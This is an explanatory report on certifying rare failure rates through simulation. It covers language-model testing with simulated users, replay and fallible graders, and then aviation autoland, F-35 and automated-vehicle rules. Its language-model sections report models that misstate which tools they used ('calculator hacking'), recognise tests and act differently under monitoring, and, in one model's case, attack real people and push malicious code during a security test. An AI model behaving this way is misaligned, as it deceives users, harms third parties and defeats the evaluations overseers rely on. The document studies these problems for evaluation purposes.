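Checking a forecast for the riskiest of a million questions requires testing about a million questions. Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts only because the larger sets were small enough to generate, and they note that those sets could have served as tests themselves. Checking forecasts for real deployment would require millions to billions of questions, which they considered prohibitively expensive. They expect the line to continue that far. A certifier who agrees is assuming that the line stays straight and no new cause of failure appears between the last point anyone checked and the limit on the certificate.

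A record of successful forecasts could still support a prior. Suppose that in 72% of past cases the true failure probability was no more than ten times the forecast, and the forecast for a new system is 10⁻⁸. An assessor could then be 72% confident in a limit of 10⁻⁷, and conservative Bayesian inference would require about 2.2 million clean trials to certify a limit of 10⁻⁶, a quarter fewer than the rule of three. But the past forecasts would need to have been for equally small failure probabilities, and testing just one of those systems to confirm a limit of 10⁻⁷ would take 30 million trials.

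## Language models tested with synthetic users and tasks

A car company has to pay for every real mile of testing, but the developer of a language model can run the finished product millions of times on rented computers. Because the model is already software, the developer can test it directly and simulate only its surroundings: the requests, the people who make them, the files and websites the model works with, and whatever is at stake if it makes a mistake. Often a second language model replaces the person who would judge whether each run was a failure.

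By the rule of three, certifying a limit of 10⁻⁶ still requires three million failure-free trials. Running that many is now feasible, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a chatbot at once. But the situations still have to come from the operational profile, and someone has to judge every outcome correctly.

Repeated runs can't make up for testing too few situations. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 real requests and has the model answer each one 3,000 times, for three million runs. The model always fails on one kind of request, which makes up one in 100,000 of those it receives in use, so its true failure probability is 10⁻⁵, ten times the limit of 10⁻⁶. There is a 99% chance that the 1,000 requests include none of that kind, in which case the model completes all three million runs without a failure. But the runs cover only 1,000 independent situations, so they support an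 upper bound of 3/1,000 on the share of requests the model mishandles.

### Simulated users

Developers who need more situations than they have recorded often have a language model play the user. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, works this way. The simulated customer is told to ask for something, such as a flight change or a return, and the agent being tested has to look up records, follow the company's rules and make the changes. A program then checks whether the database ended up in the expected state.

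Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers in 165 airline and retail tasks with 451 people. They used GPT-5.2 as the agent and compared the results with those from 31 simulators playing the same customers. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models used as simulators, and 77.8% of the time with the most lenient one. By the missed-failure inequality, that simulator missed failures in at least 14.2% of conversations, or at least 39% of the failures that occurred with people.

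The simulated customers were easier to serve. They tended to give their name, email address and order number immediately, while people often waited for the agent to ask. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. People also complained more when something went wrong. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues instructed one simulator to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits became more human, but it predicted the agent's success less accurately.

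*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, looked at how the gap varies with the task and the user. It used 18 retail tasks, chosen so that the agent's success rate with a simulated user ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, with an average of 50%. The average with American participants was close, at 45.2%, but at individual levels of difficulty the two success rates differed by 15.1 percentage points on average. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five simulated runs, and only 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five.

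Part of this difference probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. Five runs measure difficulty only roughly, since an agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has a one-in-three chance of failing all five. Other results are harder to explain that way. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulator's average error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. In a separate comparison on all 115 retail tasks, switching the simulated user from one Claude model to another raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

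The people in both studies were recruits playing a part, and real customers with their own money at stake might differ from the simulators even more. Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulators for broad comparisons, provided that people repeat a smaller set of the tasks. A developer can then compare the simulated and human results on those tasks and correct the simulator's average error by prediction-powered inference. But if the failure rate is one in a million, an error of even one percentage point is 10,000 times that rate.

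### Replaying real conversations

A developer with a product already in use can test a new model on recorded conversations instead of inventing users. It deletes the old model's last reply from a conversation and has the new model write another. The requests are real, with their typing errors and missing details, and a random sample of conversations contains each kind of request about as often as users make it.

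OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tests how well this method predicts what a model will do after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools the model had used. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but the forecasts included an improvement to the method made after the release.

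OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast across the releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Replay was particularly good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Both replay and OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts made predictions in 13 cases where the rate had changed by at least half. Replay was right about the direction in 12 of them, and the usual test in seven.

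A much simpler forecast is that each behaviour's rate will stay the same as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was no better on the overall score that the researchers had chosen in advance. Many of the rates had barely changed, which made the simpler forecast hard to beat. Where rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, replay was more accurate for eight of 11 behaviours.

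The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. If OpenAI had set a limit of 10 per 100,000, the forecast would have been well below it, while the released model's rate would have been 3.5 times the limit.

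To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and compared the results with its behaviour in the live product. The requests and the model were the same, so any difference had to come from the replay software, which was the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live software, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI has since fixed what it suspects was the main mismatch.

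Recorded conversations also reflect what people asked of the old model. If only the new model can manage a bank account, the recordings contain no requests to do so, and users may take months to discover what else it can do. The 2.5-fold figure suggests that requests changed modestly between successive versions of ChatGPT, but they could change much more when a product gains new abilities. The sample also excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data.

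In replay, as in open-loop driving simulation, the world doesn't react to the new system's choices. OpenAI's main tests covered one reply at a time, so they couldn't show how the conversation would have continued. This is a greater problem for agents, which may edit files or send messages hundreds of times in one task. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

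OpenAI had another language model invent the tools' responses. For coding tasks, it gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past responses and read-only access to some services. A third model then tried to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra information and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the original session helps less when the new agent takes a very different path, such as when it does something drastic for the first time.

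Even for single replies, the number of trials limits what replay can certify. If all 1.3 million conversations had been replays of one model without a failure, they would have supported an upper limit of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ on its failure rate. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and recommends targeted tests for anything rarer. Outside researchers have fewer conversations to replay. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private ones.

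### Graders that make mistakes

Having people grade three million conversations would be expensive, so developers usually use a program or another language model, and both make mistakes. When the automatic database check marked a τ-bench conversation as a failure, the person who had played the customer judged it successful 70.6% of the time. When the check passed a conversation, that person judged it unsuccessful or only partly successful 33% of the time. OpenAI's study used the same model-based graders for the forecasts and the outcomes, so consistent grading mistakes would largely cancel when the researchers compared the two, but would remain in the rates themselves.

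Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, describe a grader by two numbers. The *true positive rate*, TPR, is the share of real failures that it flags, and the *false positive rate*, FPR, is the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. If the model's true failure rate is θ, then

share flagged = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × θ.

Suppose the grader is wrong about 0.1% of good answers and 0.1% of failures, and the model fails once in a million conversations. The share flagged is

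0.001 + 0.998 × 0.000001 = 0.001000998.

In a million conversations, the grader flags about 1,000 good answers and one real failure. If the model never failed, the grader would still flag about 1,000 answers, and chance would move that count up or down by about 32 from one set of a million conversations to the next.

The developer could subtract the grader's expected false alarms, but only after measuring its false positive rate to within one in a million. At 95% confidence, people would have to label about 2.7 billion answers to do that. If people instead labelled three million conversations and found no failures, that would be enough to certify the model without a grader.

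Having people check only the flagged conversations takes far less work. About 3,000 of three million conversations are flagged, and if all of them turn out to be false alarms, the developer has replaced three million human judgements with 3,000. The grader may still have passed a real failure. A grader that is right 99.9% of the time overall could miss every failure, because failures make up only 0.0001% of the conversations. The limit the developer can certify is therefore 10⁻⁶ divided by the grader's true positive rate.

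Measuring that rate requires examples of failures, and people can write bad answers much more easily than they can stage car crashes. If the grader catches 29 out of 29, its true positive rate for failures of that sort is at least 90%, with 95% confidence, by the calculation NASA uses for flaws in metal. The certificate then depends on the model's own failures being as easy to spot as the written ones, but a subtle error in a long piece of code may be harder to spot.

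### The factor-of-two limit

A developer who doesn't want to make that assumption can have people label a random sample of conversations and use the grader's verdicts on the rest to make the estimate more precise. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method of correcting the grader's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

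For rare failures, the result follows from the formula for paired trials. Let s be the share of real failures that the grader flags, and v the share of its flags that are real failures. Even with unlimited grader verdicts, the variance of the estimate is at least 1 − s·v times the variance from human labels alone. The grader's mistakes are the failures it misses plus its false alarms, while the model's failures are those the grader misses plus those it catches. So if the grader makes at least as many mistakes as the model, it raises at least as many false alarms as it catches failures. At most half of its flags are then real failures, so v is at most 1/2. Since s can't exceed 1, s·v is also at most 1/2, and at least half of the variance remains.

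The limit applies when each answer is either right or wrong, people label a random sample, and the developer knows nothing about the grader's errors beyond what can be learned from those labels. It doesn't apply when people check every conversation the grader flags, because those conversations aren't a random sample and the developer assumes that the grader catches most failures. It also doesn't apply when the grader is more accurate than the model being tested, perhaps because it has an answer key or can run the model's code. But developers most need graders for their newest models, which are often better than any model available to grade them. In their experiments, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt found that the savings were even smaller than the limit.

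The condition for escaping the limit is hard to meet when the model is very reliable. If the model fails once in a million conversations, a grader that errs once in 1,000 is wrong a thousand times as often as the model. Only about 0.1% of the conversations the grader flags would be real failures, so using it would reduce the number of labels needed by about 0.1%.

Knowing in advance roughly how often the grader errs can help when human labels are few. Shen and colleagues use the human labels to set a plausible range for each of the grader's error rates, then find the failure rate that best fits all the data within those ranges. When they also grouped answers by the grader's confidence, the estimate's mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than with the strongest alternative. But the estimate is biased if the ranges are wrong.

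Collecting more verdicts from a biased grader doesn't reveal its bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies graders that compare two answers and choose the better one. GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate answer every time, even when the content was equally good. If longer answers keep winning, they may be better or the grader may favor length, and both explanations predict the same verdicts. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about which was true. The researchers could separate the two only with trusted labels or by presenting the same content in a short and a long version.

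### When the model recognizes the test

Signs that a user or task is artificial can also affect the model under test. If the model behaves differently as a result, it is itself creating a sim-to-real gap that neither more runs nor better grading will close. A model can recognize a test without behaving differently because of it, so recognition and changed behavior need separate evidence.

Williams and colleagues measured recognition in three ways. They showed complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test or real use. They also searched the written reasoning of the GPT-5.2 that had taken part, once for any statement that someone was testing its *alignment*, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, and once for any reasoning about oversight, which they call *metagaming*:

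| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Model mentioned an alignment test unprompted | Model reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

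The separate copy relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Replay contained hardly more clues than real use, which is a strong argument for using it. The measures need to be kept separate because they gave different results in the coding test. When asked, the model could identify every conversation as a test, and it reasoned about oversight in 29% of them, but it never mentioned an alignment test while doing the work.

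Newer models more often raise the question of whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in December that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which it says makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI saw more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according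 to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, and even if it does, it may behave as usual. But in the worst case, if a model recognized 96% of its tests and never failed in those, while failing as often as in real use in the other 4%, the tests would understate its failure rate 25-fold. Three million runs without a failure would then count as only 120,000, and the upper limit they support on the failure rate would rise from 10⁻⁶ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵.

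There is less evidence about how awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal signals during automated audits, and a grading model found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A certifier would need to know both the direction and the size of the effect to correct a failure rate. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI compared behaviour more directly and found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, but this doesn't show whether they failed more or less often.

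A model may also behave worse because it thinks nothing is real. During an AISI security test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said real people would be harmed, so its stated belief doesn't fully explain the attacks. The researchers advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

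According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), later models behaved better in this kind of test, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or recognition of the test. Only an improvement from training would carry over to real use.

Testers can try to separate the two explanations by running the same tasks with and without the signs of a test and comparing the failure rates. If a model fails 1% of the time when the test is obvious and 2% when it isn't, about 2,300 runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were one and two in a million, the same chance would require about 24 million runs of each. Testers may be able to afford that many runs, but they would also need a grader that almost never makes a mistake, and half the runs would need tasks that the model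 can't tell from real use.

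## What certifiers ask of a simulator

Before aviation regulators approve an airliner to land itself in fog, the manufacturer has to show that it will touch down dangerously early on no more than one landing in a million. The manufacturer typically makes only about 100 test landings. By the rule of three, 100 landings without a failure support an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate, which is 30,000 times too high, so the manufacturer uses simulation to make up the difference.

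Automatic landing is therefore the strongest counterexample to the claim that certifying rare failures requires a correspondingly large number of real trials. Regulators of automated vehicles now accept simulation too, so it matters whether the reasons it works for landing also apply to driving.

### The touchdown limits

The European limits are in EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), published by the EU's aviation safety agency:

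| Event at touchdown | Highest acceptable probability, on average | With one variable at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 60 m past the start of the runway | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Too far along the runway | 10⁻⁶ (beyond 823 m) | 10⁻⁵ (beyond 914 m) |
| Outer wheels more than 21 m from the centreline of a 45 m runway | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Forces above the structure's design limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

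For the averages, everything that affects the landing varies as it would in service, including the aircraft's weight and balance, the wind, and errors in the radio beams that guide it to the runway. For the last column, the manufacturer holds one variable at its most adverse value and lets the rest vary. A separate rule for wind takes into account how often strong winds occur.

The current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, sets the same average limits. It replaced the FAA's *AC 120-28D* (1999) and keeps that document's definition of an "improbable" event as one with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or per landing.

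Most of these events are not crashes. An aircraft that touches down 900 metres along a long runway can usually still stop on it, and one whose wheels are 21 metres from the centreline has about 1.5 metres of runway beyond them.

The average limits also apply only when the equipment is working, and manufacturers assess engine failures, faulty sensors and other malfunctions separately. The simulated landings show how far wind and normal variation scatter the touchdown point, but not how often an undiscovered software fault will cause a crash. Butler and Finelli's argument that testing can't establish extremely low software failure rates therefore still applies to the autopilot's code.

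### How the simulation reaches one in a million

The manufacturer runs landings much faster than real time, drawing the weight, wind and other conditions afresh each time. The wind comes from a model that the regulator supplies or accepts. In one of the three models in the FAA guidance, the average wind at a height of z metres is

u = U × (0.43 log₁₀ z + 0.57),

where U is the wind at 10 metres. If U is 20 knots, the aircraft meets about 29 knots at 100 metres and 11 knots at one metre, so it loses over 17 knots of wind during the last part of its descent. The model adds turbulence with a typical horizontal strength of 15% of U, or 3 knots in this case. Manufacturers also have to investigate more severe changes of wind, using records of real ones.

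One of the prescribed curves for how often each wind speed occurs is based on about 2,000 samples from UK airlines' flights around the world, far too few to measure a one-in-a-million wind. But the aircraft's flight manual can restrict automatic landings in poor visibility to the winds covered by the analysis. The limits are typically at least 25 knots for headwinds, 15 for crosswinds and 10 for tailwinds. Because pilots follow this rule, it sets part of the operational profile, and the manufacturer doesn't need to know how often stronger winds occur.

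The other advantage is that every landing produces a distance as well as a pass or a failure. Suppose touchdown points follow a bell curve centred 440 metres along the runway, about 380 metres from each of the limits at 60 and 823 metres. If the standard deviation is 80 metres, about one landing in a million falls beyond each limit. A tester can estimate the standard deviation from 100 landings, whereas counting failures in the same landings could not show that the failure rate is below 3%.

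This calculation is sensitive to small errors. With 100 landings, the estimated standard deviation could easily be 14% off. If the true value were 91 metres instead of 80, about 15 landings in a million would fall beyond each limit. The calculation also depends on the bell curve continuing well past the data, since the most extreme of 100 landings would typically be only about 220 metres from the average. A simulator can test that assumption by computing from the physics what happens when a heavy aircraft, a gust and a beam error coincide.

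For systems that guide a pilot through the landing on a head-up display, the FAA typically expects at least 1,000 simulated landings and 100 real ones. Even if the simulator were perfect, counting failures in 1,000 landings and finding none would support an upper limit of only 0.3% on the failure rate. Claiming a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ from those landings requires using the distances.

Manufacturers can also concentrate the simulation on the dangerous landings. Mumm, Löbl and Holzapfel (2016), in *Failure Probability Analysis of an Automatic Landing System*, did this for a small aircraft using subset simulation, a form of multilevel splitting. With 500 simulated landings at each stage, they could estimate a probability of 10⁻⁶ with a typical error of about 35%. They set a limit of 5 degrees on the angle between the aircraft's nose and the runway at touchdown, and found that only one landing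 in a million would exceed 2.5 degrees. The bank angle had the same limit, and only one landing in a million would exceed 3.6 degrees.

These results show that the method is efficient, but not that the aircraft is safe in every permitted wind. Mumm and colleagues capped the average wind at 5 knots, less than one standard deviation of the original distribution, and said that stronger winds still needed analysis. They did not compare the simulated landings with real ones.

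### Checking the simulator in flight

During the test landings, instruments record the aircraft's path, speed, attitude, control movements and rate of descent, along with the wind. Engineers compare these recordings with simulated landings, moment by moment, so each flight provides thousands of checks on the simulator's equations. This is much stronger evidence about the simulator than knowing only that 100 landings passed both in reality and in simulation.

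The hardest conditions to test are the strongest permitted winds, because the test team has to wait for them. EASA wants the flights to reach 100% of the steady wind used in the simulation. If that isn't possible, a manufacturer can ask it to accept at least four landings at 80% or more of the limit, on four conditions:

- The autopilot landed the aircraft with satisfactory margins and control power to spare.
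- The simulation matches the flight recordings. If the margins were good, the manufacturer may need to show this for only some of the four landings.
- The aircraft's weight and balance were close to the most unfavourable combination for landing in wind.
- Simulated landings at the full wind limit still have margin left.

The FAA guidance allows a similar option if the manufacturer has made its best effort to reach the full wind and the system is robust near the limit.

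Four clean landings are useful because the aircraft's response changes gradually with the wind. An aircraft approaching at 140 knots has to point about 5 degrees into a 12-knot crosswind to stay on course, and about 6 degrees into a 15-knot one. If the autopilot handled 12 knots easily and the simulator predicted the aircraft's movements, engineers have good reason to trust the simulator at 15 knots. The number of landings alone is very little evidence, since four successes support an upper limit of 53% on the failure probability.

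For airports at high altitude, where the air is thinner, both regulators state exactly how far the simulation may extrapolate:

| Elevation of the test landings (feet) | Highest elevation approved with simulation (feet) | Extrapolation (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| 5,000 | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| 9,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 11,000 | 11,000 | None |

The manufacturer typically makes 10 to 15 landings at the lower elevation to validate the simulator. Regulators let manufacturers add less elevation through simulation when the airport is higher.

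None of these checks compares the rarest simulated touchdowns with real ones. A programme of 100 landings will almost certainly not include a one-in-a-million event, and neither regulator's test criteria require a later comparison with airline records. Directly confirming a limit of 10⁻⁶ would take three million automatic landings in service without the event. The certificate therefore depends on engineers' confidence that the physics they checked in ordinary landings also holds in extreme ones.

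### What a learned system lacks

That confidence has good grounds in automatic landing, but most of them are weak or missing for a neural network that drives a car or controls a robot:

| Support for the simulation | Automatic landing | Learned driving or robot system |
|---|---|---|
| Known physics | Covers the aircraft's motion and the forces on its landing gear | Covers brakes, tyres and motors, but not how a network interprets an image |
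| Measured surroundings | Wind is easy to measure, and the manual can cap it | Nobody has a full list of situations or their frequencies |
| Continuous margins | Touchdown distance and angles change gradually with conditions | A car can keep a safe distance on every trip until it misses an obstacle |
| Narrow task | One manoeuvre on a known runway | Many tasks, often among people who react to the system |

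The largest difference is in perception. A landing system finds the runway from radio signals and measures its height by radar, so a simulator has to reproduce the errors in only a few measurements. A driving network may receive millions of pixels, and engineers have no equation for predicting which small changes to those pixels will make it overlook a pedestrian.

### The F-35's simulated battles

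Even when the physics is well understood, building a simulator that an independent tester will accept can take years. The F-35 fighter's Joint Simulation Environment is one example. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports to Congress on whether new weapons work, needed to know how the aircraft would perform against modern air defences and enemy fighters. According to the office's annual reports, American test ranges could not reproduce those threats in realistic numbers, so the test plan included 64 simulated missions, flown by pilots in realistic cockpits.

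In 2015, the F-35 programme abandoned a simulator that its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, was developing and gave the task to a US Navy team in Maryland. The team had to model the aircraft, its sensors and weapons, and the enemy systems, then check the models against flight data and other evidence. Pilots didn't finish the 64 scored missions until September 2023. The Pentagon approved full-rate production the following March, after years of delay caused partly by the simulator.

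The simulator let testers study battles they could not stage, but it was never meant to measure a failure rate of one in a million. Even if the 64 missions had been real and all successful, they would have supported only the claim that the chance of failure was below about 5%.

### The European assessment for automated vehicles

The flight-test criteria are specific to landing an aircraft, so a car manufacturer can't use them. The EU has adopted a general procedure for judging simulators. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of driving systems for fully automated vehicles. These systems must not pose an "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines as a higher overall risk than that of a human-driven vehicle in comparable service.

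The approval process includes physical tests, such as pedestrians crossing and other cars cutting in. Manufacturers may also use simulation if they pass a *credibility assessment*, which determines what they can use the simulator for. They have to:

1. Keep every version of the simulator that produced evidence for the approval, and trace each result to its version.
2. Show that the people who validate and use the simulator are competent.
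3. Document the data behind the simulator and show that the validation data covers the functions they want to simulate.
4. State the simulator's purpose, assumptions and limitations, and justify the size of the difference they will tolerate between simulation and reality.
5. Assess how severe the consequences of an error could be and how much the approval depends on the simulator. Some tools need a full assessment and others need none.
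6. Check the code, estimate numerical errors, and search for combinations of inputs that make the simulator unstable or unrealistic.
7. Find out which inputs affect the results most, and calibrate those with particular care.
8. Choose measures for comparing simulation with reality, such as detection rates, positions over time or the moment when the car brakes. They then show that the two agree within the stated tolerance, in scenarios that cover as much of the intended operating conditions as possible.
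9. Estimate the uncertainty in the inputs, parameters and structure of the simulator, calculate its effect on the results, and add safety margins where needed.
10. Put all this in a "simulation handbook" and keep it up to date for as long as they use the simulator.

The approval authority has to assess the documents. It may also carry out physical tests to check the simulator, but it doesn't have to.

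Following this demanding list would expose many of the problems described in earlier sections. A manufacturer that used a crude camera model, for example, would have to justify that choice. But no step requires the simulator to reproduce a minimum share of real failures, or limits how often it may pass a vehicle that would fail in reality.

Two provisions come close. The regulation defines "critical scenarios" to include unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability, so manufacturers have to consider how the vehicle would handle them. Manufacturers must also choose enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulator "will perform in the same manner" in scenarios outside that set. This second provision requires evidence that agreement in the tested scenarios extends to untested ones, which the two-world proof shows the trials alone cannot provide. The regulation leaves the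 manufacturer to find a justification.

Suppose a manufacturer draws 300 scenarios at random from normal driving, runs each in reality and in simulation, and finds that the car brakes at nearly the same moment in both every time. By the rule of three, simulation and reality could still disagree in 1% of scenarios. If the car should fail no more than once in a million scenarios, a simulator that missed every failure could easily pass this test.

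The manufacturer can also validate the simulator in parts, such as the camera model and the vehicle model, or test the whole system together. The regulation lists both as options, with the choice depending on the simulator's structure and purpose. Validating in parts carries the risk Lambertenghi and colleagues warn about, that parts can match reality separately but not in combination.

Under the EU's small-series scheme, manufacturers can register no more than 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) started lifting this limit, so far only for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a space at no more than 30 km/h. The Commission added parking tests, such as stopping for the smallest person the system can detect on a ramp or behind a bend, but left the credibility assessment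 unchanged.

Parking is closer to automatic landing than city driving is, because it happens in a restricted area and the car can usually stop within a few metres. But the car still has to recognise people, and a simulator could model that incorrectly.

### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The forum adopted identical requirements under two treaties, the 1958 and 1998 agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement will recognise one another's approvals, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada, does not provide for mutual recognition.

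The version under the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. In a treaty notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the 62 member countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect when that period ends unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13) object. UN officials expect it to enter into force in January 2027.

According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft for the 1998 agreement sets no single performance figure that every vehicle must meet. Manufacturers instead present a *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell, backed by evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads.

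*New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a report from the Emirati news agency WAM, says the driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver and virtual test tools must meet "strict credibility criteria". The report mentions no separate requirement that the tools reproduce rare failures. The United Nations had already included a credibility assessment for simulators in its regulation on driver-assistance systems, under almost the same title as the EU's.

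The effect of the new criteria will depend largely on how authorities interpret them. Officials are still writing guidance on what evidence manufacturers should provide, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Without a common standard, one authority might accept a few hundred ordinary comparisons while another asks for evidence from staged near-crashes. Under the 1958 agreement, the more lenient approval would be valid in the other country too.

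### Monitoring vehicles after approval

Both sets of rules also require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service. Under the EU regulation, they must notify the authorities without delay of any collision that injures someone seriously enough to need medical assistance, sets off an airbag or causes damage above a certain threshold. They have a month to report certain other problems, such as a vehicle operating outside its approved conditions or failing to reach a safe stop when needed.

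The manufacturer must also show in a yearly report that the vehicles' record is consistent with the safety performance assessed before they went on sale. If much of that assessment came from simulation, the report is a check of the simulator's predictions against reality. This is the closest the European rules come to testing the simulator on rare events.

The size of the fleet determines how rare those events can be. Suppose a manufacturer has 1,500 vehicles, one year's registrations under the small-series limit, and each drives 50,000 miles a year, roughly the average for Waymo's cars. Together they would cover 75 million miles in a year. At the rate for human drivers in the US, that distance would produce about 58 crashes with reported injuries, so it would soon be clear if a simulator had badly underestimated such crashes. But it would produce less than one death on average. A year without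 a death would support an upper limit of 4 deaths per 100 million miles, almost four times the human rate.

Manufacturers could learn more about their simulators from monitoring if they reran each reported event in simulation to check whether the simulator reproduces the real failure. The EU's reporting rules don't require this comparison, but they do require manufacturers to describe new scenarios that led them to fix a serious safety problem.

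Monitoring, like building confidence in a fleet in stages, relies on evidence from vehicles already on public roads. Waymo's 2026 recalls over flooded roads and construction zones show that monitoring can find faults that remained after earlier testing, but only once the cars have encountered those situations.

### The arguments over accepting simulation

Regulators have a strong practical reason to accept simulation. Without it, a manufacturer would have to either drive hundreds of millions of miles before approval, exposing the public to an unproven system, or test only the situations it could stage on a track. In simulation, it can test thousands of variations of a dangerous situation without risking anyone's life. The rules also combine simulation with physical tests, audits of the company's safety management, and monitoring after sale, which may reveal errors in the simulator.

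A general procedure is also easier to keep up to date than a fixed test. The European Commission regulation cites the wide differences between driving systems and between simulators as a reason for a flexible, risk-based framework. Richard Damm, who chairs the UN working party behind the new rules, told AFP that they had won the support of all the major markets without weakening safety, The Korea Herald reported.

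The international motoring federation (FIA) is more cautious. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, welcomes the rules but says people should see them as the start of an evolving framework, not as "definitive validation" of the technology. Researchers have raised more specific objections. Koopman and colleagues argue that simulation doesn't reduce the driving needed to discover unknown situations, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a simulator can match observed failure rates without being accurate.

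Regulators need not reject simulation because of these objections, but an approval based on a credibility assessment is a judgement about the quality of the manufacturer's engineering and evidence, which is weaker than a certificate that the vehicle fails less than once in a million uses. The two are easy to confuse because aviation regulators use simulation to support a numerical limit of that size. They can because engineers understand how an aircraft responds to wind, and because the limit applies only to touchdown performance.

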